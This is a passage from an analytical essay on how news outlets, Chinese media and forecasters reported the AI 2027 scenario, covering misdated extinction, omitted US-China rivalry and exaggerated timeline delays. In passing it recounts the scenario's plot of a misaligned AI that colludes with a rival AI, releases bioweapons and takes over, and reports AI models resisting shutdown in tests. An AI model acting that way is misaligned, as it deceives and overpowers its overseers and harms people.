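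The BBC's example is driverless cars, which people had expected to fill the streets ten years earlier but which were only starting to appear in some cities. The example is a good warning about forecasts in general, but it applies less well to the intelligence explosion, which happens inside data centres and doesn't depend on roads or regulators. It applies better to the later part of the scenario, in which factories are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

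Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, describes the slowdown ending, in which people could unplug the most advanced AI, go back to a model they trust more, and use it to work out how to make smarter AIs that share human goals. Those AIs would solve many of the world's problems. He still calls the result "a really, really scary situation", because such a tiny group of people would have so much power. Kokotajlo had made the same point in the 80,000 Hours film, and the BBC deserves credit for including it in a film only eight minutes long.

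The narrator introduces the hopeful ending as what happens if "the AI world slows down its race". In AI 2027, only OpenBrain slows down, while DeepCent keeps going, and the treaty with China comes after superintelligence has arrived. A viewer might conclude that the hopeful ending depends on every company agreeing to stop, which would make it sound less likely than the one in the scenario.

Larsen's median for AGI had been 2031, but he doesn't talk about dates in the clips the BBC used. Nothing else in the film indicates that the authors expected events to unfold more slowly than in the story.

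### "Predicts" and "imagines"

The narrator uses the verb "predict" six times when describing AI 2027. Eight other statements begin with milder wording, such as "in the scenario" or "the researchers imagine".

The film switches between "predict" and "imagine" with no obvious pattern. It uses "predict" for Agent-3 starting work on Agent-4 by midsummer, but "imagine" for the exhausted engineers trying to keep up. It uses both verbs for human extinction, "predict" in the opening when it says humanity will be wiped out, and "imagine" five minutes later when it describes the AI releasing biological weapons. The scriptwriter may have just wanted to avoid repeating a word. But someone who stopped watching after the first minute would have heard only that AI 2027 predicts extinction.

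Kokotajlo and colleagues used the word "predict" before the BBC did. Their website gives "predictive accuracy" as their goal, and AI 2027 begins with "We predict". But that sentence predicts that superhuman AI will have an enormous impact over the next decade, and extinction comes in only one of the two endings. In a few more seconds, a narrator could have said that they expect AI to transform the world, and that it kills everyone in the ending they found more plausible.

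The Pidgin article goes further and says the researchers think AI will kill people with invisible bioweapons. It does not describe the slowdown ending.

The pictures probably made the problem worse. A narrator can say "in the scenario", but a realistic shot of marching protesters looks the same whether it shows a forecast or a fantasy. *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?* (Kanchwala, 2025), published in India's Free Press Journal on 4 August, recommended the film. Kanchwala noticed the irony of using AI to make it, yet the headline still read "Chilling Footage Of Exactly How It Will Happen".

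### How mid-2030 became 2035 and 2037

In the original race ending, Consensus-1 kills humanity in mid-2030. Several people who retold the story got this date wrong, though it is easy to check.

The BBC's narrator says the biological weapons come in the mid-2030s. The year is 2035 in the film's chapter list, and humanity dies "within a decade" in the video's description. The opening suggests a later date, somewhere between 2035 and 2040, since the narrator puts the age of leisure about ten years away and the extinction within five years of that.

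Much of this could come from misreading "mid-2030" as "mid-2030s", a difference of about five years. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that after the extinction "the new decade dawns" with robots spreading through the solar system, and they mean the 2030s. Anyone who placed the extinction in the mid-2030s would have to take the new decade as the 2040s, which would also explain why the narrator says that a new era dawns by 2040.

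The 2035 in the chapter list could be the same mistake, with somebody turning "mid-2030s" into 2035. Or it could come from the original, where the sentence after the one about the new decade begins "By 2035". That sentence describes rings of satellites around the sun, about five years after everyone has died.

The phrase "within five years" may have a separate source, an earlier draft of the script that counted from the film's release in the summer of 2025. Counted that way, the phrase would have been correct, because mid-2030 was just under five years away. This is a guess, like the other explanations here.

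In Kanchwala's article, humanity dies out by 2037. In the BBC's description, AI will "go rogue in 2027" and cause extinction within a decade. Kanchwala repeats the phrase about going rogue in 2027, so she may well have counted ten years from then. But her headline has "the next ten years", which points to 2035, ten years after the film's release.

The Pidgin article's title means roughly "Is this how AI could destroy human beings in 2027?", which treats the year in the scenario's name as the date of extinction. The first sentence says that people will disappear within ten years. The article later gives the correct date, the "middle of 2030", for when humanity becomes a nuisance to the AI, but a caption under a picture of an AI-run hospital dates the "AI utopia" to 2035. The correct date may therefore be an accident. A translator working from "mid-2030s" could have dropped an "s" that someone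 else had wrongly added.

The later date was still circulating the next winter. In a blog post of 22 January, The NESS (2026), a sceptics' society in New England, wrote that the scenario's events all happen by the mid-2030s. In the post, the AI decides that people are "holding them back", which is very close to the BBC's wording, while AI 2027 has no such phrase at that point. A Guardian story from the same month gave the date as mid-2030.

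| Account | When humanity dies |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Mid-2030 |
| BBC World Service, opening of the film | Within five years of a utopia "about a decade from now" |
| BBC World Service, later narration | Mid-2030s |
| BBC World Service, description | Within a decade |
| BBC World Service, chapter list | 2035 |
| BBC, Pidgin article | 2027 in the title, within ten years in the first sentence, mid-2030 in the text |
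| Kanchwala | By 2037 |
| The NESS | By the mid-2030s |
| The Guardian, January 2026 | Mid-2030 |

The 2035 date for the extinction is wrong. "Within a decade" and "by 2037" are both true of an extinction in mid-2030, but few readers would guess from them that it comes so early.

The mistake also changes the story by adding several years between the peace deal and the killing. The BBC's narrator says that "years go by" while people enjoy their new AI leaders. In the original, America and China make the deal in 2029, so this period lasts eighteen months at most. The film also keeps AGI in 2027, so its later extinction date does not reflect the authors' longer forecasts.

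### Other short accounts

The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*, published in mid-2025, is a digest of other people's articles. It begins with reports of AI models that resisted being shut down in tests, then takes its account of AI 2027 from an essay by Marcus. It says that superintelligence "could emerge by 2027" and might pursue its own goals. This is more cautious than the BBC's "predict", and the article doesn't mention either of the scenario's endings.

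Marcus had called the scenario "scary and vivid" before dismissing it as "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He thought there were almost certainly many years, if not decades, left to prepare, because chatbots predict patterns of words and lack true understanding. An editor at The Week put "scary and vivid" in the line under the headline and left his dismissal for the second half of the piece.

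Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, got the story from the *New York Times*. Il Sole's English edition changed Roose's "two to three years" for AI to surpass human intelligence to "by 2027". But the writer immediately asks how much truth there is in such predictions and describes the scenario as a thought experiment.

The table compares the two BBC pieces, Kanchwala's article and The Week's digest with Roose's article as The Star reprinted it.

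| Piece | Endings mentioned | Authors' own uncertainty | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Star | Neither | Only about life in 2030 | Ali Farhadi |
| The Week | Neither | No | Gary Marcus |
| BBC World Service, film | Both | No | Gary Marcus |
| BBC, Pidgin article | Race ending only | No | Gary Marcus |
| Kanchwala | Race ending only | No | Unnamed |

This small, hand-picked sample can't show how often the press made these omissions. Digital Journal, for instance, quoted the authors' introduction, including the words "best guess". But the pattern in the table matches what had happened with Roose. All five writers included a critic of the forecast, and none explained that the authors themselves thought AGI would probably come after 2027. Marcus is the critic in three of the five, so readers of several of these pieces may have encountered fewer critics than they thought.

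At least one academic paper also left out the AI 2027 authors' doubts. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), posted that December, groups AI 2027 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to its abstract, both assert that superintelligent AI "will almost certainly destroy or render humanity obsolete" within ten years. The slowdown ending alone shows that this is too strong for AI 2027.

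The Pidgin article includes a section on China, which the film lacks. The BBC asked Yundan Gong, an economist at King's College London who specialises in Chinese technology, how people there had received AI 2027. She said that most of the discussion was on informal forums and personal blogs, where people treated it as something like science fiction, and that the scenario hadn't caused the kind of policy debate it had in America. She also contrasted the Chinese and American governments' attitudes to competition over AI. That week Premier Li Qiang had proposed international cooperation on AI at a conference in Shanghai, a few days after President Trump published a plan for America to dominate the field.

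## Coverage in Chinese in the first week

The Chinese discussion that Gong described to the BBC began within a day of the scenario's launch. Two bloggers, jeanne_ and eeeee, examined nine early examples in *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss risks from AI. They searched Chinese news outlets, video sites, forums and blogs, then looked for more with Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web. All nine items date from 4 to 6 April 2025. Judging by the bloggers' descriptions, four leave out the rivalry between America and China, which drives much of the scenario's plot.

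| Item | Date | Known audience | US-China rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Era article, also on Sina Finance and The Paper | 4 April | Unknown | Absent |
| Zhihu discussion | Opened 4 April | 155,480 views | Argued over at length |
| Weibo post | 4 April | Not given | Brief mention |
| Liu Wei's blog | 4 April | Not given | Covered |
| 7okis's video on Bilibili | 5 April | 105 views | Mostly covered |
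| Juejin post | 5 April | 24 views | Covered |
| Excerpt from Patel's interview on Bilibili | 6 April | 844 views | Absent |
| Liu Pangpang's post on Tencent News | 6 April | One like, one comment | Absent, apart from a joke |
| Yumiok blog | 6 April | Not given | Absent |

The two videos and the Juejin post had low engagement, with 973 views between them, but a single discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site similar to Quora, had about 160 times as many. The two bloggers' conclusion that engagement was low everywhere is therefore wrong about Zhihu. Nobody knows how many people read the article on Sina Finance and The Paper, but it may have had the largest audience of all.

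### A timeline without China

AI Era, a WeChat account about AI, published an article on AI 2027 less than a day after the scenario's launch. The account has millions of followers, according to Duff's *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). The article's headline described a doomsday timeline in which "ASI Takes Over the World in 2027, Humans Become NPCs". ASI is artificial superintelligence, and NPCs are the background characters in a video game. Sina Finance, a big financial news site, republished the article, followed by The Paper, a state-run news site.

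AI Era's timeline has eight entries, from the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 to Agent-5 gathering power in December 2027. It skips the middle of 2026, when, in the original scenario, China commits itself to catching up and sends all the new AI chips it can make or smuggle to one datacentre, which holds a tenth of the world's computing power for AI. The timeline also leaves out China's theft of Agent-2 and dates the model's creation to March 2027, a month after the theft in the original.

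The plot makes much less sense without China, because fear of losing the lead to DeepCent is the main argument for keeping Agent-4 running. Someone who had read only AI Era's timeline would not know why people kept building such dangerous machines.

The writer probably left out the China plot deliberately. The article ends with criticism from Ali Farhadi and Kevin Roose and with Kokotajlo's estimate of a 70% chance of catastrophe, all of which are in Roose's *New York Times* article. Roose's article opens with Chinese spies stealing American secrets, so if the writer had read it, they had a second source for the same plot.

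### Who kept the rivalry

The bloggers jeanne_ and eeeee considered an anonymous post on Juejin, a site for programmers, the most faithful retelling. The post, titled "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article", had 24 views. It covers the race, the stolen model and both endings, and even mentions Taiwan. The two bloggers think the author could include all this because the post was labelled as fiction.

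Liu Wei covered much of the same ground on his personal blog without that protection, though he referred to China as "East Big". He told readers that Chinese spies steal an American model, that China stays behind despite desperate efforts, and that its AI betrays it in secret talks with the American one. He also compared the scenario's dates with later ones from surveys of AI researchers and from the forecasting site Metaculus, and argued that AI 2027 overlooked shortages of energy and data. He wrongly said that China founds DeepCent in 2026, and he left out the slowdown ending. The blog runs on WordPress, which is hard to use from mainland China, so Liu may live elsewhere. If he does, his frankness is weak evidence of what mainland bloggers felt able to publish.

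Unlike Liu, whose readers could easily have thought that disaster was inevitable, the video-maker 7okis told the slowdown ending. His walkthrough on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, leaves out that ending's protests against the Chinese government in 2030. He told viewers to look up the race ending themselves, so they didn't hear from him that it ends in human extinction.

The other Bilibili video is the first 46 minutes of Patel's three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, with Chinese subtitles. It stops before the parts on the race with China, misalignment and who should control powerful AI. The bloggers took this as a sign that someone preferred to avoid those subjects. They may be right, but the excerpt is the opening quarter of the interview, so the uploader could also have just stopped subtitling early. It also ends well before Alexander's remark about a 20% chance.

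On Tencent News, Liu Pangpang called the scenario scaremongering but still worth reading. The bloggers write that he removed the geopolitics entirely, but their own translation of his timeline includes the line "China fully awakens", followed by a joke that it had already woken up ahead of schedule. They also wrongly write that AI 2027 presents misalignment as a rivalry between America and China, when the misalignment is between an AI and its own makers. Such errors matter to anyone who has to rely on the bloggers' summaries of the Chinese texts.

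### The argument on Zhihu

The most popular item, and one of the frankest, was a Zhihu thread in which more than 36 people answered a user who had asked what others thought of the predictions. Many complained that the scenario was biased against China. One called it "full of anti-China sentiments" and, claiming that 28% of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants, asked why its former employees hated China. Some wanted Beijing to take Taiwan or be tougher on America.

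Two users dismissed the forecast as "semi-science fiction" that might be meant to influence American policy. Another user, Hu Yiming, accepted that AI might progress quickly, but questioned the scenario's assumptions about how hard AI would be to align and thought developing AGI in secret was risky. One user took the scenario more seriously than the rest because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up well.

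The complaint about bias is understandable, because China is behind for most of the story and its best-known success is a theft. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that the repeated references to stolen models made AI 2027 sound like more "China bad" noise. The commenter thought the story would have worked better if Chinese companies had competed with good models of their own, especially after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. But the American characters don't come out well in the race ending either. The plot seemed to encourage some Americans to race, as one critic concluded from Vance's answer about a pause, but it put off many Chinese readers.

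### Seventy-six pages

AI Era described AI 2027 as 76 pages long, and so did the Yumiok blog two days later. The PDF has 71 pages, as stated in AINews' English-language newsletter article *AI 2027 Report Predicts Superintelligence, Global Upheaval Within Years*.

A shared mistake is much better evidence of copying than a shared fact. Two writers who open the same PDF will both find 71 pages, so they can agree on 71 without either having seen the other's work. But there are many ways to get the number wrong. If careless writers were equally likely to put down any of ten wrong numbers, two of them working separately would make the same error only one time in ten, whereas one who copied the other's number would match it every time.

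The copying may not have been direct. Both writers could have taken the figure of 76 pages from a third article, or from a version of the document that was 76 pages long. The bloggers also point out that several items list the same milestones, but this is weaker evidence of copying, because the milestones largely follow the scenario's headings.

The page count also affects how to count the omissions. Yumiok mentions automated programming in early 2026, self-improving models in 2027 and Agent-5 gathering power at the end of that year, all of which are in AI Era's timeline. If Yumiok's author was summarising AI Era, the China plot may already have been missing, in which case two of the four omissions come from one decision.

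### Who took China out

The bloggers think the writers probably censored themselves, cutting anything that might get an account deleted. They are less sure about AI Era's article, which they say could reflect a cautious author, an editor's guidance, a publisher's rules, or an order from the authorities.

The evidence can't show which of these possibilities is correct, because each would produce the same published text. Telling them apart would require a draft, an editor's instructions or an account from someone involved. The possibilities also overlap, since a writer may leave out what they know an editor will reject.

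The timing makes an official order about AI 2027 in particular less likely, because it would have had to reach AI Era within a day of the launch, although a standing rule about China and AI could already have been in place. The article appeared on WeChat first, so the editors at Sina Finance and The Paper probably weren't the ones who removed China. Duff also attributes the shortened timeline to AI Era.

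If officials had interfered in April 2025 to suppress pessimism about AI, the extinction would have been the obvious thing to cut, but AI Era put doomsday in the headline and left out China. Officials might still have had that motive. According to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*, the Chinese government promotes AI as an economic engine and may be silencing people who are pessimistic about it. For example, censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars.

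Some omissions may have had nothing to do with politics. A short column in Business Weekly Taiwan on 24 April, which its author posted in English under the bloggers' study, warns that AI could slip out of human control by 2030 but doesn't mention a race between America and China. Douthat's newsletter about the scenario didn't mention China either. Neither publication is subject to mainland censorship. A reader on LessWrong suggested that someone should do the same analysis of Western coverage. Without it, there is no way to tell how often writers leave China out even when they are free to mention it.

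A search like this also can't find posts that censors have already deleted. If censors had removed the most outspoken posts before the bloggers looked, the remaining posts would seem more cautious than what people had written.

The bloggers still hoped to use censorship as a clue to Beijing's thinking. They reasoned that if China's leaders came to see AGI as a matter of national security, they might block foreign forecasts more consistently and issue an official line of their own. The AI 2027 website was accessible in China without special software, which the bloggers thought could mean that this hadn't happened yet. Readers offered more ordinary explanations, such as that China's firewall blocks particular sites and often takes months to block even popular ones. A delay looks less likely now, because Duff found the scenario still freely accessible in his 2026 study, but censors may not care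 about a long document in English. Nine items from three days are at best a starting point for measuring a change.

### Later coverage

Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, collected 61 mainland Chinese items about four Western essays on advanced AI. More than 20 of them were about AI 2027, and 60% of these mentioned competition between America and China, though usually only in passing. The share was similar in the study of the first week's coverage, at five out of nine (56%).

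They disagree much more about the size of the audience. Duff estimates that AI 2027 coverage had over a million readers in China. Most items in his whole collection had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, while the three small items with view counts in the first study each had fewer than 1,000. His collection evidently included more large outlets. He puts total views of the Zhihu discussions of AI 2027 at nearly 200,000, so the thread the bloggers found accounted for more than three quarters of them in its first weeks.

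Like the bloggers, Duff thinks individual writers and editors made most of the cuts, and he adds that their audience may find new technology more interesting than geopolitics. His best evidence of deliberate removal is a translation of a different essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of it but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Lack of space can explain such an omission in a short summary, but not in a nearly complete translation.

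The same gap appears in an article of 30 April 2026 from Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry. *AI末日论* (roughly, "AI doomsday theory"; Zhang, 2026) opens with Consensus-1 releasing biological weapons to make room for solar panels and robot factories, and keeping a few people as pets. Zhang dates this to 2035, the same mistake as in the BBC film's chapter list. The article doesn't mention the race with America. Zhang mentions that AI 2027 offers another way out, but describes it as countries putting more resources into regulation and safety research. In the original slowdown ending, only the American company slows down and America still comes out on top, which a Chinese state newspaper might prefer to leave out.

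At least one Chinese-language page, BTW Media's *Former OpenAI researcher revises AGI timeline, pushing superintelligence hopes into the 2030s*, reported that Kokotajlo now expected AGI in the early 2030s instead of 2027. Its title is in English, but its summary is in Chinese. The page is a poor source, apparently assembled by software, since it classifies its own headline as an internet infrastructure institution.

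## The longer forecasts and the newspaper stories of January 2026

Between April 2025, when AI 2027 came out, and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. But that January, several newspapers reported a seven-year delay in superintelligence, from 2027 to 2034. Reporters had compared the year in the scenario's plot with a single run of a new computer model.

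### The forecasts before the headlines

Lifland was the first to lengthen his forecast. In July 2025 he moved his median from 2031 to 2033 after the team corrected mistakes in its timeline model, presumably including some that titotal had found. He also cited "downlift", which seems to mean evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down. In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2028 to the end of 2029 after talking to Greenblatt, the researcher who had answered Newman's argument about bottlenecks.

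These dates come from a history of both men's forecasts that the AI Futures Project published in response to the newspaper stories. In that history, AGI means an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

| Forecaster | Date | Median for AGI | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2025 | 2027 | No change since December 2022 |
| Kokotajlo | February 2025 | 2028 | Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
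| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | 2028 | No change |
| Kokotajlo | August 2025 | End of 2029 | Conversation with Greenblatt |
| Kokotajlo | November 2025 | 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | December 2030 | The new AI Futures Model |
| Lifland | December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the old timeline model gave earlier dates than he expected, and AI did better on RE-Bench |
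| Lifland | April 2025 | 2031 | The two finished variants of that model |
| Lifland | July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift" |
| Lifland | November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model |
| Lifland | January 2026 | January 2035 | The finished model, with his own adjustments |

These changes are small beside the earlier ones. In 2018 Kokotajlo's median was around 2070, and in 2021 Lifland's was 2060. Both men moved their dates decades earlier before AI 2027 came out, and then pushed them back by a few years.

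In November Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He added that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still", and that his usual answer was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On November 22 the team added its note to the scenario's introduction, explaining that 2027 had only been the most likely year and linking to its latest forecasts. Any reporter who opened the website in January could have read this note.

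Most of the change in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts that newspapers reported in January had happened by the autumn. The team treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, so Kokotajlo's median moved by less than six months between November and January. Lifland's moved earlier by about six months, which may just be rounding.

### A new model on New Year's Eve

The AI Futures Project released its new model on 31 December. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains how the model works and why it replaced the models published with the scenario.

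Like the simpler of the old models, the new one starts from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can handle. The forecasters extend that trend and guess how long the tasks must be before an AI is an automated coder, able to do all of an AI company's coding work. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, describe this milestone as the point where the company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. The automated coder is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder in AI 2027.

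The model then adjusts the trend, slowing progress if the supply of chips, money or researchers grows more slowly and speeding it up as AI helps with the research. The forecasters also assume that each doubling in the length of tasks may become easier than the last, although users of the model's website can turn that assumption off.

After the automated coder, the model tracks what the team calls research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Once an AI matches the best human researcher at this, AI companies no longer need people for research. The pace after that depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some runs superintelligence arrives within months, and in others the intelligence explosion stalls until the company gets more chips. An AI counts as superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is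 twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

With every setting at its median, the old models gave 2027 or 2028 for the superhuman coder, and the new one gave 2032. The team described this as a shift of roughly three to five years in "our median for full coding automation". It attributed the shift mostly to improvements in how it modeled AI's help with research, and less to new evidence about AI. The old model had assumed that AI would speed up research a lot before it could do all the coding, an assumption titotal had attacked in June.

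Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, explained in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) that improvements to AI get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so a company needs more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. If AI makes researchers 20% more productive while the next improvement becomes 20% harder to find, progress does not speed up. According to Wiblin, the team overlooked this in its first round of modelling, and including it pushed the forecasts back by one to two years.

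Both forecasters adjusted the model's dates. With Lifland's settings, the model's date for the automated coder was late 2030. He moved his own median to the middle of 2032, mainly because the model might contain unnoticed mistakes and AI companies might run short of data. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, when he forecast the superhuman coder for 2030 instead of the model's December 2028, and he now thought his 2030 date looked better than the model's. His personal forecast for coding had moved by about two years, less than the three to five in the team's summary.

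Kokotajlo's intuition clashed with the model. He mostly followed the model, but he gave some weight to his sense that full automation of coding couldn't be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. His median forecast for the automated coder that winter was late 2029.

A single date leaves out most of what the two men believed. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by mid-2027, a few months after the superhuman coder appears in the scenario, and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

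### The Guardian story and its retellings

On 6 January the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The Irish Examiner also ran the article, under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

The text was more careful than the headline. The reporter explained that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess for fully autonomous coding and that some of the authors had longer timelines. The reporter also described extinction as one possible ending, correctly dating it to mid-2030, and gave the new forecasts as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

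Right after mentioning 2034, the Guardian quoted Kokotajlo's November post on X, which said timelines were now "a bit longer still". It cut "around 2030", the only date he had given, from the end of the post, so "a bit longer" appears to mean 2034 in the article. Readers also could not know that he had written the post weeks before the new model came out.

The Guardian interviewed three other people, and two of them gave reasons to expect slow change. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said that many people had pushed back their timelines as they realised how "jagged" AI's performance was, with AI doing some things very well and others badly. Murray was speaking about forecasters in general, but *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, a Croatian article in Bug based on the same material, gives this uneven performance as the main reason Kokotajlo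 changed his own mind. Kokotajlo did think progress had been slower than in the scenario, but the team had said that corrections to its model mattered more.

Other outlets retold the story within days, and some of them changed the dates:

- Bug's headline means "He predicted that AI would destroy humanity by 2027, but now he has changed his mind". That is about three years too early for the race ending.
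- TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, wrote on 7 January that humanity might die out by the mid-2030s. So did the Romanian broadcaster in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* (roughly, "The end is coming later"). The Guardian had it right, so these writers either misread "mid-2030" themselves, as the BBC's scriptwriter may have done, or copied someone who had.
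- Ensonhaber's *Yapay zeka insanlığı ne zaman yok edecek*, a Turkish article about when AI will destroy humanity, gives 2034 for autonomous coding in its summary and for superintelligence in its text.
- Prothom Alo's *এআইয়ের ‘অতি-বুদ্ধিমত্তা’ আসবে আরও দেরিতে*, from a Bangladeshi newspaper, keeps both new dates in the right places. But it leaves out the fact that some of the authors had longer timelines.

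Antena 3 at least kept the Guardian's qualification about "most likely". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), published on 7 January, changed it. Its writer reported Kokotajlo as adding that 2027 had been "only a central estimate" and never a certainty. A central estimate normally means a median, but Kokotajlo had written that the team's timelines were longer than 2027. Her quotations from Murray and another of the Guardian's experts make the same points as the Guardian's in different words, so she either interviewed them again within a day or put paraphrases in quotation marks. She did tell readers that AI 2027 has an ending in which humanity survives, which the Guardian had only implied.

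The American business magazine Inc published the least accurate of these accounts. Sheridan (2026), in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, opens by claiming that Kokotajlo predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain has only just acquired Agent-3 by then, and humanity survives for another three years. Sheridan's next sentence mentions that AI 2027 came out in April 2025, which may be the source of the mistaken month.

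She also embellished the story of Vance and the Pope, writing that Vance read AI 2027 and later urged Leo to help the world avoid the outcomes it describes. Vance mentioned the paper and his hopes for the Church's leadership in the same interview, but he didn't connect them.

### Checking the authors' complaints

The AI Futures Project responded on 27 January, three weeks after the Guardian's story. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead wrote that the articles contained "substantial errors" and asked people not to assume that the articles accurately represented the team's views. They named the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post.

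They accused the Guardian, Inc and the Mirror of implying that the team had been confident about 2027. They were clearly right about Inc, where Sheridan wrote that Kokotajlo and several peers had "announced" what would happen by April 2027. The Mirror also suggested a good deal of confidence by saying in its headline that an expert would reveal "exactly how long is left" until the end of humanity.

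The complaint is too harsh on the Guardian, which called the date a "most likely" guess and didn't present it as certain. But the reporter wrote that "some" of the authors had longer timelines, when at least four of the five had medians later than 2027. Kokotajlo was one of them, so readers would have wrongly counted him among those who had expected it in 2027.

The team also complained that every outlet but Inc had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the result the new model gives when each of its settings is at its median. The Guardian did this when it wrote that autonomous coding was likely in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* made the same comparison, although its reporter correctly described 2027 as the most likely year.

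The comparison is made worse because a run with median settings isn't the same as a median forecast. Suppose a project has three steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, so setting all three to their medians gives a total of three years. But the chance that all three go quickly is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Usually at least one step takes ten years, and the median for the whole project is twelve years.

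Something similar seems to have happened with 2034. The team's correction indicates that its website displayed this date for superintelligence with Lifland's median settings. But Lifland also wrote that his own median for AGI, January 2035, was a year and a half earlier than the model's output. The model's median for AGI, allowing for uncertainty in the settings, must therefore have been around the middle of 2036. The single run with median settings reached superintelligence about two years before the model's median date for AGI, even though AGI is easier to achieve.

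Lifland gave AGI even odds of arriving by January 2035 and could hardly have expected superintelligence to come first, so 2034 wasn't his median for superintelligence either.

The team also objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Mirror and the Post had presented this output as Kokotajlo's view. The Guardian's article does leave that impression, because its headline is about one expert and its text attributes the new dates to "Kokotajlo and his co-authors". Kokotajlo's own median for the automated coder was late 2029, not the early 2030s.

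This criticism applies less to The Independent. Its reporter attributed 2034 to the group's "new modelling" and separately reported that Kokotajlo's own prediction was now "around 2030". A reader of the whole article could have learned that the two dates differed, but not why they differed or that Kokotajlo's was for AGI. The team had left Inc out of this criticism too, yet Sheridan made the mistake more clearly than anyone, writing that "Kokotajlo forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034".

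The Post also faced a separate complaint that it had compared 2027 with the new medians Kokotajlo had posted on X. If it did, this was a much smaller mistake. Subtracting 2027 from his median of December 2030 gives between three and four years, about a year too many.

### Seven years, or two and a half

A fair measure of how much someone has changed their mind compares their earlier and later forecasts of the same event, using the same kind of date. The table makes this comparison for both men and shows the newspapers' comparison at the top.

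| Comparison | Earlier date | January 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, in the newspapers | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation | Early 2028 | Late 2029 | Just under 2 years |
| Lifland's median for full coding automation | 2030 | Mid-2032 | About 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

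The seven years are twice the actual change in Lifland's AGI forecast and nearly three times the change in Kokotajlo's. These figures assume that a forecast giving only a year means the middle of that year. Kokotajlo's change could be anywhere from two years, if his "2028" meant December, to almost three, if it meant January.

AI 2027 depicts AGI arriving in July 2027, but Lifland's median forecast when it was published was already 2031, about four years later. He then pushed his median back by another three and a half years. A reporter who compares the scenario's date with Lifland's new median counts a delay of seven and a half years, but Lifland changed his own forecast by less than half of that.

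The two rows about coding are slightly less reliable because the team had replaced the superhuman coder milestone with an easier one. If the team had kept the old milestone, both differences would be a little larger.

Forecasts for superintelligence, which would come after AGI, may have moved further than those for AGI. In April 2025 Lifland expected about a year between the superhuman coder and AGI. By January 2026 his medians for the automated coder and AGI were two and a half years apart. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder, but in December 2025 Lifland gave only a 30% chance that it would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three years.

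The authors had become more doubtful about both when coding would be automated and how quickly everything else would follow. The second is arguably more important to the plot of AI 2027, in which AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in less than a year. The Guardian mentioned only the dates, so its article exaggerated how far Kokotajlo had moved and missed some of what had changed.

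A clue to the mistake appeared in The Independent, which told readers that the new modelling predicted "about a three-year delay", with superintelligence in 2034. But three years before 2034 is 2031, not 2027. The reporter may have taken the three years from the team's "3-5 year shift" or from the gap between 2027 and Kokotajlo's "around 2030". Either way, the figure was close to the actual shift in both men's AGI forecasts, and it was the most accurate figure in the January coverage.

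### How much was the authors' fault

Some of these errors had nothing to do with the authors. Nobody at the AI Futures Project had suggested that the world would end in April 2027 or cut "around 2030" from Kokotajlo's post. With the other errors, the authors had made the reporters' job harder than necessary.

The most obvious problem is the title, because someone who sees "AI 2027" and then reads that its authors expect AGI in the 2030s will naturally think the forecast has moved back by that much. Kokotajlo had encouraged this reading at the launch, when he told Roose that the team predicted AI agents better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 "or so".

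Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in January 2025, but no longer by April. Lifland told AXRP that at publication basically everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. Counting from January 2025, Kokotajlo's median changed by about three and a half years, which is only half of seven years.

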